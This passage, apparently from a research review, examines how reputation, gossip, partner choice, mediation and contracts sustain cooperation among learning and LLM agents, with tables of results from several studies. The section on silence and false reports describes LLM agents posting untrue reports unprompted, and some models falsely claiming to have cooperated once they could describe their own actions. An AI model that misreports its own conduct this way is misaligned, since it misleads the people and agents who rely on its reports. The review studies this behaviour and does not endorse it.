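The reward may explain more of the cooperation than the gossip does. Suppose a share $x$ of the other agents cooperate, no one shares opinions, and reputations have settled. An agent that always cooperates earns $2x$ from the game and has a reputation of 1, for a total of $2x+1$. An agent that always defects earns $2x+1$ from the game. Cooperators rate it −1 and defectors rate it 0, so its reputation is $-x$ and its total is $x+1$. Cooperation therefore earns $x$ more than defection.

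The program penalizes defectors directly instead of leaving other agents to refuse them help, so a competent learner should come to cooperate even if no agent ever reacts to anyone's reputation. Showing agents the opinions while leaving reputation out of the reward would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of other agents' reactions, but Wu kept reputation in the reward, at the same weight, in all the reputation experiments.

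### Wider sharing in Harvest

Wu's second game, Harvest, is more complex. Ten agents move around a grid, see only nearby tiles and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and don't grow back where none are left. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. An observer gives a bad signal to an agent that eats one of the last two apples in view, and a good signal to one that stands beside such an apple and leaves it. If no apples are in view, the observer gives a bad signal to every agent it can see. An agent that fires at another in good standing also gets a bad signal.

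Without reputation, agents stripped the field of apples and ended up collecting about 50 each per game of 1,000 steps. Agents with reputation collected more than 110 each, even at a radius of zero, and the yield rose with the radius. Wider sharing also improved sustainability, which Wu measures as the average step at which agents collect their apples. Without reputation, this figure fell from about 480 to 260 during training, because agents learned to eat most of the apples early.

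Unlimited sharing made the distribution of apples less equal. Agents aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations. Wu suggests that when everyone can recognise an agent as bad, the others remove it from play so often that it has little chance to repair its reputation. Limiting sharing to a radius of 5 kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality.

Even the agents with a radius of zero did not rely on private information alone, because the program averages the whole population's opinions at every radius. It uses that average in each agent's reward and in the rule about firing the beam. The large gain over agents without reputation therefore does not show what private opinions can achieve alone. Comparisons between radii are more informative because the reward has the same form at every radius.

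All agents report their opinions truthfully. In Harvest, a liar might gain by turning others against its rivals, since every agent out of play leaves more apples for the rest. Wu leaves such strategic gossip to later work. Unlimited sharing also requires 720 opinions a step for the whole group, because each agent needs eight other agents' opinions about each of its nine peers. A local radius reduces this number but does not cap it, because many agents may gather in one place.

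### Gossip in words

An early experiment with LLM agents supplied reputations without gossip. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, from 2024, had twelve agents play a donor game for twelve rounds. A donor could give away any amount of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. The program gave the donor information about the recipient's recent behavior and left the language model to interpret it. No pair met twice. After each game the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

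All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned significantly more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. The Claude agents developed increasingly complex rules against free-riders, while the GPT-4o agents grew less trusting over the generations. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that the same access to reputations can lead to very different levels of cooperation.

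In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents write each other's reputations. Under its system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), the recipient of each decision posts a public message about the donor. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes fewer than 150 words. The language model judges whom to trust without using a formula.

The main game has nine agents and 36 rounds. Each round pairs two agents, and every possible pair meets exactly once. Helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5. Agents cannot choose their partners. The instructions only ask for short messages, and even if every message were full length, the complete log would be only 5,400 words, so the length limit hardly constrains the agents.

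The experimenters compared this gossip with no gossip and with a one-bit signal (1 or 0). In one version, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, no one told them what the digits meant. The table gives the percentage of cooperative decisions, averaged over five runs. The first four models are chat models, and the experimenters classed the other four as reasoning models.

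| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | One bit, no agreed meaning | One bit, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
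| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |

Agents in the "known end" column knew that the game would last 36 rounds. All the others believed it would continue indefinitely.

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, but the size of the effect was less predictable in a market of six sellers and six buyers where buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 per cent. With GPT-4o Mini, it rose only from 0 to 13 per cent, and the agents' average earnings did not improve.

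### Reasoning models and chat models

When agents knew which round was the last, the four reasoning models almost always defected, as the equilibrium requires, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls such behaviour irrational over-cooperation. A group of only agents that cooperate this often collects nearly all the available gains, but in a mixed group a more strategic agent could exploit them.

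Reasoning models also responded more to the value of future payoffs than other models did. In this game, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if a payoff in the next round is worth at least a fifth as much as the same payoff now. The experimenters told some agents to value next-round payoffs at only a tenth. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner then never cooperated, o4-mini cooperated 1 per cent of the time, and Kimi-K2-Instruct cooperated 52 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated every time.

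DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the fairest comparison of chat and reasoning modes because it ran in both. With gossip, it cooperated 94 per cent of the time in chat mode and 100 per cent in reasoning mode, and in both modes it always defected if it knew when the game would end. The gap was wider in a version of the game where both partners choose at once, with 68 per cent cooperation in chat mode and 100 per cent in reasoning mode. So reasoning probably has some effect, but much of the variation in the table may come from other differences between the models.

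The prompts also told agents how to check whether a strategy was an equilibrium. Removing this advice lowered average cooperation from 86 to 83 per cent in the main game and from 65 to 56 per cent in the two-way game, though some models cooperated more without it. Each agent wrote reflections on its past games and kept them in memory. Without these reflections, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped cooperating entirely, while the other six models cooperated at least 97 per cent of the time.

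### One bit or a paragraph

The one-bit signal worked well only when agents knew what it meant. Averaged over the eight models, cooperation was 86 per cent with written gossip, 77 per cent with a signal whose meaning was agreed, and 43 per cent with a signal that had no agreed meaning. For o4-mini, removing the agreement lowered cooperation from 99 to 20 per cent. In one example without an agreed meaning, an o4-mini donor defected because it could not count on others to read the signals in any particular way. The o4-mini recipient had the same meaning in mind as the donor and marked the defection with a 0, as the convention would have required.

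*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that binary signals cannot fully replace written gossip, because four models cooperated less with a binary signal whose meaning was agreed in advance. The evidence is thin, since none of the four differences is larger than about 1.2 times its standard error, and the other four models cooperated at least as much with the signal as with text. Written gossip has a clearer advantage when there is no agreement on what the signal means, because language models can already interpret praise and criticism.

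### Silence and false reports

The experimenters tested the effect of silence by adding an agent that always defected and never posted. The others helped it less as reports of its defections accumulated. Its silence may have made it easier to punish. Only recipients report in this game, so no one complained about donors who refused to help it. An agent that defects and also complains about every refusal would be harder to isolate.

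One silent agent among many that report is also a mild case. Agents in ALIGN lose nothing by posting and are prompted for a message after every decision, so the experiment does not test the free-rider problem that arises when reporting takes effort.

Some agents made false reports without being told to lie. A Qwen3-235B-Instruct agent accused a donor that had just helped, and a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a defector for cooperating. In a further test, donors could post their own account of what they had done. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time, and at least 97 per cent of their reports were true. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent in LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 in Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 69 to 0 in Qwen3-235B-Instruct. LLaMA 4 Maverick's reports were true 15 per cent of the time, which matches its cooperation rate and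 is consistent with it always claiming to have cooperated.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes ALIGN as robust to untruthful communication, which is fair for five of the eight models. For the other three, adding a channel for self-praise made cooperation collapse, even though recipients could still contradict the lies. Most models also coped with two attackers who coordinated their lies.

### Reputation beside repetition, mediation and contracts

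Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation:

- Under repetition, the same players meet in every round and remember what happened.
- Under reputation, the program assigns new partners at random each round and shows each player what its partner did in the last three rounds. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games.
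- Under mediation, players can let a mediator act for them according to a public plan. For example, it may cooperate if everyone delegates to it and defect otherwise.
- Under contracts, players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The players proposed mediators and contracts and then voted on them. Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played in every combination and were told to maximise their own points. Under the reputation mechanism, the only cap was on how many past rounds were shown. Players could not send messages or choose partners, and the models judged for themselves whom to trust.

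One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0). In the public goods game, three players can pay into a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among them. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers would both do well by naming a high price, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

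In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
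| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Reputation came close to contracts in the trust game but had no benefit in the traveller's dilemma. Theory does not predict such gaps. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, given enough history and a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, and some mechanisms make full cooperation much easier to reach.

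A contract does this by changing the payoffs of the current round. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 from the game and 2 from the contract, and the defector earns 3 − 2 = 1. If both defect, each earns 1. Each player therefore earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Neither needs to trust the other or think about later rounds, and the group needs only one player who can write a good contract.

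Reputation offers no such certainty. A player gives something up now in the hope that strangers will read its record and reward it later, and several parts of that process failed:

- Many records started badly. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, models other than the two Gemini versions defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time.
- A good record earned little. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Players lack a record only at the start, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game went on.
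- The models were often unsure what others would do. This uncertainty appeared in 58 per cent of their reasoning under reputation, a far higher rate than under the other mechanisms.

The version with more information scored lower in all four games, though the difference was large compared with the reported errors only in the public goods and trust games. This fits poorly with the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which observers need such information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. In further tests of the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, agents cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, which should have reduced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

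These scores do not show that written gossip works better than a record of actions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* used a benefit five times the cost, almost no discounting of the future, and groups in which every agent ran on the same model. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma used a benefit only twice the cost, an 80 per cent chance of another round, and groups that mixed different models. Each of these differences makes cooperation harder in CoopEval.

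Contracts were also enforced perfectly and at no charge. Tewolde and colleagues could not test reputation in their most favourable setting, a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to at least 0.99 in that simulation, partly because the weaker models disappeared. Reputation might have improved as well.

### Voluntary warnings and a global score

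Contracts did much worse in a market where agents had to negotiate each one. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one good and benefited only from consuming the other two. It could respond to an offer by accepting, refusing, or taking the goods and delivering nothing. Each agent could trade with seven to nine fixed neighbours and kept a record of its own dealings with each. Messages had no cap, and agents used the language model to judge whom to trust.

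In every condition, agents could send private messages to neighbours and broadcast warnings to everyone. One condition added nothing else. Another added a global score for each agent, which started at 1.0 and which the program updated after every trade:

$$\text{new score} = 0.9 \times \text{old score} + 0.1 \times \text{outcome},$$

where the outcome was 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a defection. The experimenters also added agents that always defected: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table gives the total utility per honest agent.

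| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change neighbours, with scores | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Voluntary broadcasts only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |

The global score left honest agents about 9 per cent worse off than voluntary broadcasts alone. Ng and Shen do not explain why, and they ran each condition only once, so the difference may be due to chance. One weakness of the formula is that a newly arrived defector has a score of 1.0, the same as a trader with a perfect record, and must defect seven times before its score falls below 0.5. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because honest agents were already 35 points behind in the first 50 rounds, before any new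 defectors arrived.

The safer conclusion is that the score added little to what the agents already knew. They remembered their own partners, heard public warnings and started with at most nine neighbours. A global score should be more useful to agents that often meet strangers, and it may also help more when agents can use it to choose new partners. Ng and Shen's condition modelled on a system called RepuNet, where agents saw scores and their neighbours could change, came second.

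Contracts held back trade because agents had to propose, review and sign a separate one for each exchange. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 under voluntary broadcasts. About 30 per cent of the 4,817 proposed contracts expired or were refused, and agents breached 21 per cent of those that came due. Delegating a trade to the mediator took a single action. A cap on messages would probably widen the gap between contracts and mediation, since every contract takes at least a proposal and a reply before any goods move.

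### What a single number saves and loses

In the example with twenty agents and one query a round, agent 4 would need 18 queries to learn what the other eighteen agents think of agent 9, but only one if it could look up their average as a shared score. The reports could also be shorter. If every query in a round led to a report, the reports would total 20 bits at one bit each, compared with 3,000 words at 150 words each. Someone would still have to collect the reports and publish the scores.

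Averaging loses some of the information in those reports. On Wu's scale, an agent rated 1 by half the group and −1 by the other half has a reputation of 0, the same as a stranger. In Ng and Shen's market, a newcomer that has just cheated its first partner has a score of 0.9, and so does a trader that has just defected for the first time after a hundred honest trades. Showing the number of observations beside the score would distinguish these cases, and Ng and Shen's agents did see such counts.

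A single number also leaves out the reason for an act, so a score that only counts refusals has the same weakness as image scoring. A written message can explain why an agent refused to help, but this helps only if the reader believes it. The designer can instead write a scoring rule that separates justified from unjustified refusals, as Wu's does by giving no bad signal when two defectors meet. This takes no extra messages, but the designer must anticipate which circumstances will matter.

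A second bit would cover the most important case. One bit could record whether the donor helped, and the other whether the recipient was in good standing at the time. Together they distinguish the four situations that simple standing and stern judging need to tell apart, if agents agree on who is in good standing. None of these experiments tried a two-bit report. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents similar information as a raw history, which seemed to do more harm than good. They leave reputation systems with built-in norms to future work.

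## Choosing partners and returning favours

An agent that keeps the same partner needs no shared scores or gossip, because it can return favours from memory. Diau (2025), in *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, says that to do this an LLM agent must tell its partners apart, estimate how likely each one is to repay help, and help less when it keeps giving more than it gets. The simplest version needs one bit of memory per partner.

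### The chance of meeting again

Suppose agents 4 and 7 help each other at every meeting, and each copies what the other did last time. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. If agent 4 refuses once, it saves $c$ now, but agent 7 withholds $b$ at their next meeting. If they meet again with probability $w$, refusing doesn't pay as long as

$$wb>c, \quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad w>\frac{c}{b}.$$

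The same threshold applies to an agent that plans never to help again. It collects $b$ once and then nothing, while an agent that always helps earns $b-c$ per meeting over an expected $1/(1-w)$ meetings. Helping earns more if $(b-c)/(1-w)>b$, which simplifies to $w>c/b$.

With $b=2$ and $c=1$, the chance of meeting again must exceed one half. If agents 4 and 7 meet every round, the game only has to last more than two rounds on average. Suppose instead that the program pairs the twenty agents at random each round, and that the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. The chance that a given pair meets again before the end is

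$$w=\frac{\delta}{19-18\delta},$$

which exceeds one half only if $\delta$ exceeds 0.95. The game must then last more than 20 rounds on average. Staying with one partner thus makes reciprocity possible in a game a tenth as long. Language models also did better with fixed partners in CoopEval, where repetition produced far more cooperation than reputation among reshuffled players.

### What a defector loses when partners can leave

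A defector with a fixed partner loses that partner's goodwill. When agents choose their partners, a defector can also lose the chance to deal with anyone else who knows what it did, but it can move on to new partners. Suppose agent 9 cheats each of its 19 peers once, and each victim drops it without telling the others. Agent 9 earns 2 in each of 19 rounds, 38 in all, and nothing after that. A cooperator in a stable pair earns 1 a round, so it needs 38 rounds to match that total. In a group of a thousand agents, the cooperator would need almost 2,000 rounds.

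Records can stop this much sooner. If strangers recognise and turn away a defector with probability $q$, cooperators earn more than defectors when $q>c/b$, the same condition as when agents meet at random. Partner selection makes this condition easier to meet under a cap, because an agent needs a lookup only when it considers someone new, and one lookup can cover a partnership of 30 rounds.

Delay also deters defectors. If a defector needs $s$ empty rounds to find each new victim, it earns $b/(1+s)$ a round, which is less than $b-c$ if

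$$s>\frac{c}{b-c}.$$

With $b=2$ and $c=1$, agents that cheat and move on gain less than they would by cooperating if they spend more than one empty round per victim. A cap on queries can cause such delays, so it can protect a group against these agents.

### What leaving costs under a cap

The victims of defection face the same delay. To leave agent 7, agent 4 must find and test a replacement. In the earlier example, where half the peers give good answers 90 per cent of the time and half only 50 per cent, this takes about 15 queries, of which about 11 get good answers.

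If agent 7 has slipped from 90 to 80 per cent, 15 queries to it would bring 12 good answers. Leaving would lose agent 4 about one good answer at first and gain it a tenth of a good answer per query afterwards, so it is worthwhile only if agent 4 has more than about 24 queries left. Agent 4 would also need about eighty observations to notice the change. Under a tight cap, an established partner can therefore put in a little less effort at almost no risk. But it would lose the partnership if it fell to 50 per cent, since no stranger would be worse.

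In an experiment with people, cooperation fell as checking a new partner became more expensive. Participants in *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 15 rounds. Each round, they could drop one neighbour or ask for a randomly chosen new one. Before accepting a newcomer, they could check that person's latest action, in some versions for a fee. When checking was free, about 80 per cent cooperated in the final round. The figure was 55 per cent when a check cost about half the gain from a cooperative partner, and 35 per cent when it cost almost the full gain.

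Cooperators checked 95 per cent of prospective partners when checks were free, but only about 60 per cent at the higher price. Defectors almost stopped checking once they had to pay, since they lost nothing from a bad partner. A cap on queries differs from a price, but it could do similar damage by making agents accept partners unchecked. *Dynamic Networks and Reputation*, from the Spanish research institute BIFI, also credits reputation for the cooperation observed among people who could change their links.

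### How fast ties must change

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 ties each. An agent either helps all its neighbours or none of them, and successful strategies spread. An agent with a defecting neighbour can also try to move that tie to one of the defector's other neighbours, chosen at random. If agent A wants to leave defector B but B wants to keep A, A succeeds with probability

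$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.005(\Pi_A-\Pi_B)}},$$

where $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ are their total payoffs. If the two earn the same, A gets away half the time. If the defector earns 30 more, A's chance falls to 46 per cent.

The outcome depends on $W$, which measures how fast ties change relative to strategies. When the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, defectors take over if ties are fixed or change slowly, but cooperators eliminate them once $W$ passes about 4. Santos and colleagues cite a theoretical rule for fixed networks under which cooperation would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost. The threshold for $W$ rises with the number of ties because each agent has more of them to correct.

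This last result is encouraging for agents under a cap, which can keep only a few partners. But a cap also limits how fast they can replace those partners. An agent that can change one tie a round and reconsiders its strategy every round has a $W$ of at most 1. If it reconsiders every five rounds, $W$ can reach 5. These figures are a rough guide, because the threshold of 4 applies to a large population with 30 ties per agent.

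The simulated agents also know which neighbours defect, so they never use a round to test anyone. Defectors may learn to change ties quickly too. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, describe an arms race between cooperators and defectors over how fast they adjust their links.

### Experiments with people

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation declined when people's ties were fixed, reshuffled at random or could be changed only occasionally, but persisted when people could change their ties often. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), who reused the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, report that groups averaged 20 people. Cooperating meant giving up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour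 received 100, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

The formula for repeated play implies that reciprocity could have worked even with fixed ties, since 0.8 is greater than 50/100. It probably failed because each person had to choose one action for all neighbours. Someone who withheld help to punish a defector had to withhold it from cooperators too, whereas cutting a tie punishes only the defector.

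In the slow condition, the program picked 10 per cent of pairs each round and let one member of each pair make or break the link. In the fast condition, it picked 30 per cent. With 20 people there are 190 pairs, so each person made about one such decision a round in the slow condition and three in the fast one. However, because the program chose the pairs, a person in the slow condition had only a 5 per cent chance per round of being able to drop a particular defector. The average wait for that chance was 20 rounds, and games lasted five rounds on average. In the fast condition, the average wait was about seven rounds.

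People needed far fewer partner changes when they could choose whom to add or drop. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, capped partner changes in groups of 24 who played 12 rounds. Players saw up to five past actions of every other player. They could drop a partner at will but needed the other player's consent to form a new link. One change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly, while a single change had little effect. Larger allowances raised cooperation further, but by less and less, and Wang and colleagues found no critical rate.

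Wang and colleagues also found that players rarely used their changes to punish, with deletions making up only 10 per cent of changes. A cooperator lost one point a round by keeping a link to a defector but earned four from a new link to another cooperator, so adding a link was the better use of a limited number of changes. When they raised the loss from a defecting partner to five points and made links between two defectors unprofitable, deletions rose to 22 per cent. In seven of nine games, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in nine of the twelve rounds. Allowing 23 changes a round instead of five made little difference, so the payoffs, rather than the cap, had discouraged deletions.

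The trade-off between adding and dropping partners is weaker in the example with twenty agents. An agent with one query a round can deal with a new partner only by dealing less with an old one.

### Learning agents that choose partners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether selfish learning agents could discover this kind of cooperation. Each round, every agent picks one partner for a prisoner's dilemma. The partner cannot refuse, and any number of agents may pick the same one. Before choosing, an agent sees every other agent's latest action, but nothing older. Agents learn whom to pick and how to play through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. They have no formula for trust, and their only reward is their payoffs.

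With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they went through four phases:

1. At first they defected against everyone, because they had not yet learned to choose partners.
2. After about 2,500 training episodes, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents retaliated against defectors, and exploitation declined.
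4. By about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

Choosing partners well therefore hurt cooperators at first and helped them only after enough agents had learned to retaliate. More random exploration sped up the phases but lowered final cooperation. With too little exploration, the agents never reached a cooperative outcome, even in twice as many episodes.

Anastassacos and colleagues call the winning strategy tit-for-tat, but an agent using it copies its opponent's latest action, which was often towards someone else. This is closer to image scoring than to returning a favour. As with image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record, so fewer agents choose it as a partner in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and could earn the most, but they relied on others to punish defectors.

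Cooperation lasted here, although image scoring breaks down in theory. A likely reason is that a good record brought an agent more games as well as better treatment in each one. No extra game could lower an agent's total, because the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Adding a constant to every payoff makes a difference when agents compete to be chosen, but not when the number of games is fixed. Wang and colleagues make the same point about links between people.

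The assumption that agents have a free view of everyone's latest action is generous, because in a group of twenty it gives each agent 19 observations a round, compared with one answer under the cap in the running example. The same research group later studied reputation in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that later work confirmed the benefit of partner selection for learning agents.

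### RepuNet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, combine reputation and partner choice for LLM agents in RepuNet, the system that inspired one of Ng and Shen's market conditions. Twenty agents start with no links, and a link from one agent to another marks the second as a partner the first is willing to meet again. After an interaction, an agent makes several judgements:

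- It updates its peer-reputation for the partner, which consists of a short description and a score from −1 to 1.
- It updates its self-reputation, a similar record of how it thinks others see it.
- It decides whether to connect to the partner, or to disconnect if they already have a link.
- It decides whether to gossip about the partner and, if so, picks one listener.

The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, considering the speaker's reputation and how much earlier gossip it has found unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the agent the gossip is about. It may cut a link to that agent because of what it heard, but it can't form a link to an agent it has never met. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula, and the design sets no cap on messages or links.

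Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, residents talked to one another and decided every five rounds whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent proposed how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the proposer could then keep to the agreement or break it.

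The table gives the percentage of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

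Gossip added only two to four points, so agents did almost as well with first-hand evidence alone. That is encouraging for groups that can send only a few messages, though agents in a group of twenty with unlimited encounters have plenty of chances to learn about each other directly. The gossip may also have carried few warnings, since about 90 per cent of it was positive in the energy-saving scenario.

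The experiments don't show how much partner choice contributed, because none of the four conditions kept reputations while assigning partners at random. Agents in the "neither" condition could still form links, so freedom to choose was not enough without reputations. Self-reputation could also have raised cooperation on its own. Agents are prompted to judge reputations partly by "pro-sociality", the inclination to help and cooperate, so each agent regularly writes an assessment of its own helpfulness.

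### Does RepuNet depend on altruists?

Ren and colleagues told ten of the twenty agents to be altruistic or community-minded and ten to put their own interests first. If all agents played equally often, RepuNet cannot have raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 93 per cent simply by letting the altruists find one another. Ten altruists who always cooperated would account for only 50 percentage points, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. Without RepuNet, overall cooperation was 9 per cent, so even the altruists can have cooperated at most 18 per cent of the time.

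The altruists may still have been necessary to get cooperation started. They gave the group an early supply of partners worth keeping, which made a good reputation valuable to everyone else. In the theory of indirect reciprocity, cooperation likewise spreads only if enough agents follow the rule from the start. All three scenarios used the same even split, so they cannot show whether two altruists, or none, would have been enough instead of ten.

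Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, raise the same question about people. Being able to change partners might lead even egoists to cooperate to attract others, or it might work only among people already inclined to cooperate. Their experiment compares groups of egoists, groups of prosocial people and groups with half of each. The same comparison would show how far RepuNet depends on its altruists.

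### Reputation and team selection in Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied partner choice in 188 games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and one good player, Merlin, know who is evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, the players discuss it and vote, and any evil member of an approved team can secretly sabotage the mission. The good side needs three successes in five missions, but even then the evil side wins if it correctly guesses who Merlin is.

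All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. Each could send one message per proposal and was prompted to use no more than two sentences. The program dealt new roles at random for every game and revealed them at the end. In most games, agents carried written observations about the other players into the next game and judged for themselves whom to trust.

The main evidence on selection comes from one series of 50 games among the same five agents. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the agents' notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining 30, the two most praised players joined approved teams 150 times, 46 per cent more than the 103 times for the two least praised. Leaders can choose themselves, but the difference was still 38 per cent without those cases.

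Agents tended to choose partners with good reputations, although a comparison of four players in one series cannot establish that the reputations caused the choices. Some of the praise may reflect which roles players happened to get. The notes described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player who was good more often in the early games would therefore have received more praise, even though past roles don't predict the next one.

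The study provides much less evidence about cooperation. Good players cannot sabotage a mission and evil players win by doing so, so there are no selfish agents who might cooperate for the sake of their reputation. Memory might still help the good side recognise its opponents. Across groups of five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. That gap could be due to chance, and in five-player games the evil side won six out of ten with or without memory.

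Choosing partners by reputation also gives a saboteur a reason to behave well at first. In five-player games, evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort and in 27 of 76 at low effort. Some agents came to distrust the records of past games. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role.

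## When agents form pairs, cliques and hubs

Agents that choose partners by reputation or return favours tend to go back to the same few partners. A cap on communication might strengthen this tendency, since it leaves few queries for trying anyone else. But agents can also develop favourites by luck among equally good partners, and LLM agents can settle into pairs even without a cap on messages.

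### A simple model of habit

The following model is an illustration, not a description of how LLM agents choose. It adapts the simplest case in Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*. Each of twenty agents sends one message a round, and every message gets an equally useful reply. An agent starts with a weight of 1 on each of its nineteen peers and adds 1 to a peer's weight after every reply. Agent $i$ writes to agent $j$ with probability

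$$p_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}.$$

Agent 4 begins with a 5.3 per cent chance of choosing any given peer. If agent 7 replies in the first round, agent 4's chance of choosing it again rises to 2/20, or 10 per cent, and every other peer's chance falls to 5 per cent. Later rounds do not correct this chance advantage, because each peer's expected share after the next round equals its current share. The shares move a lot in the early rounds and then settle, because each new reply is a smaller part of the total.

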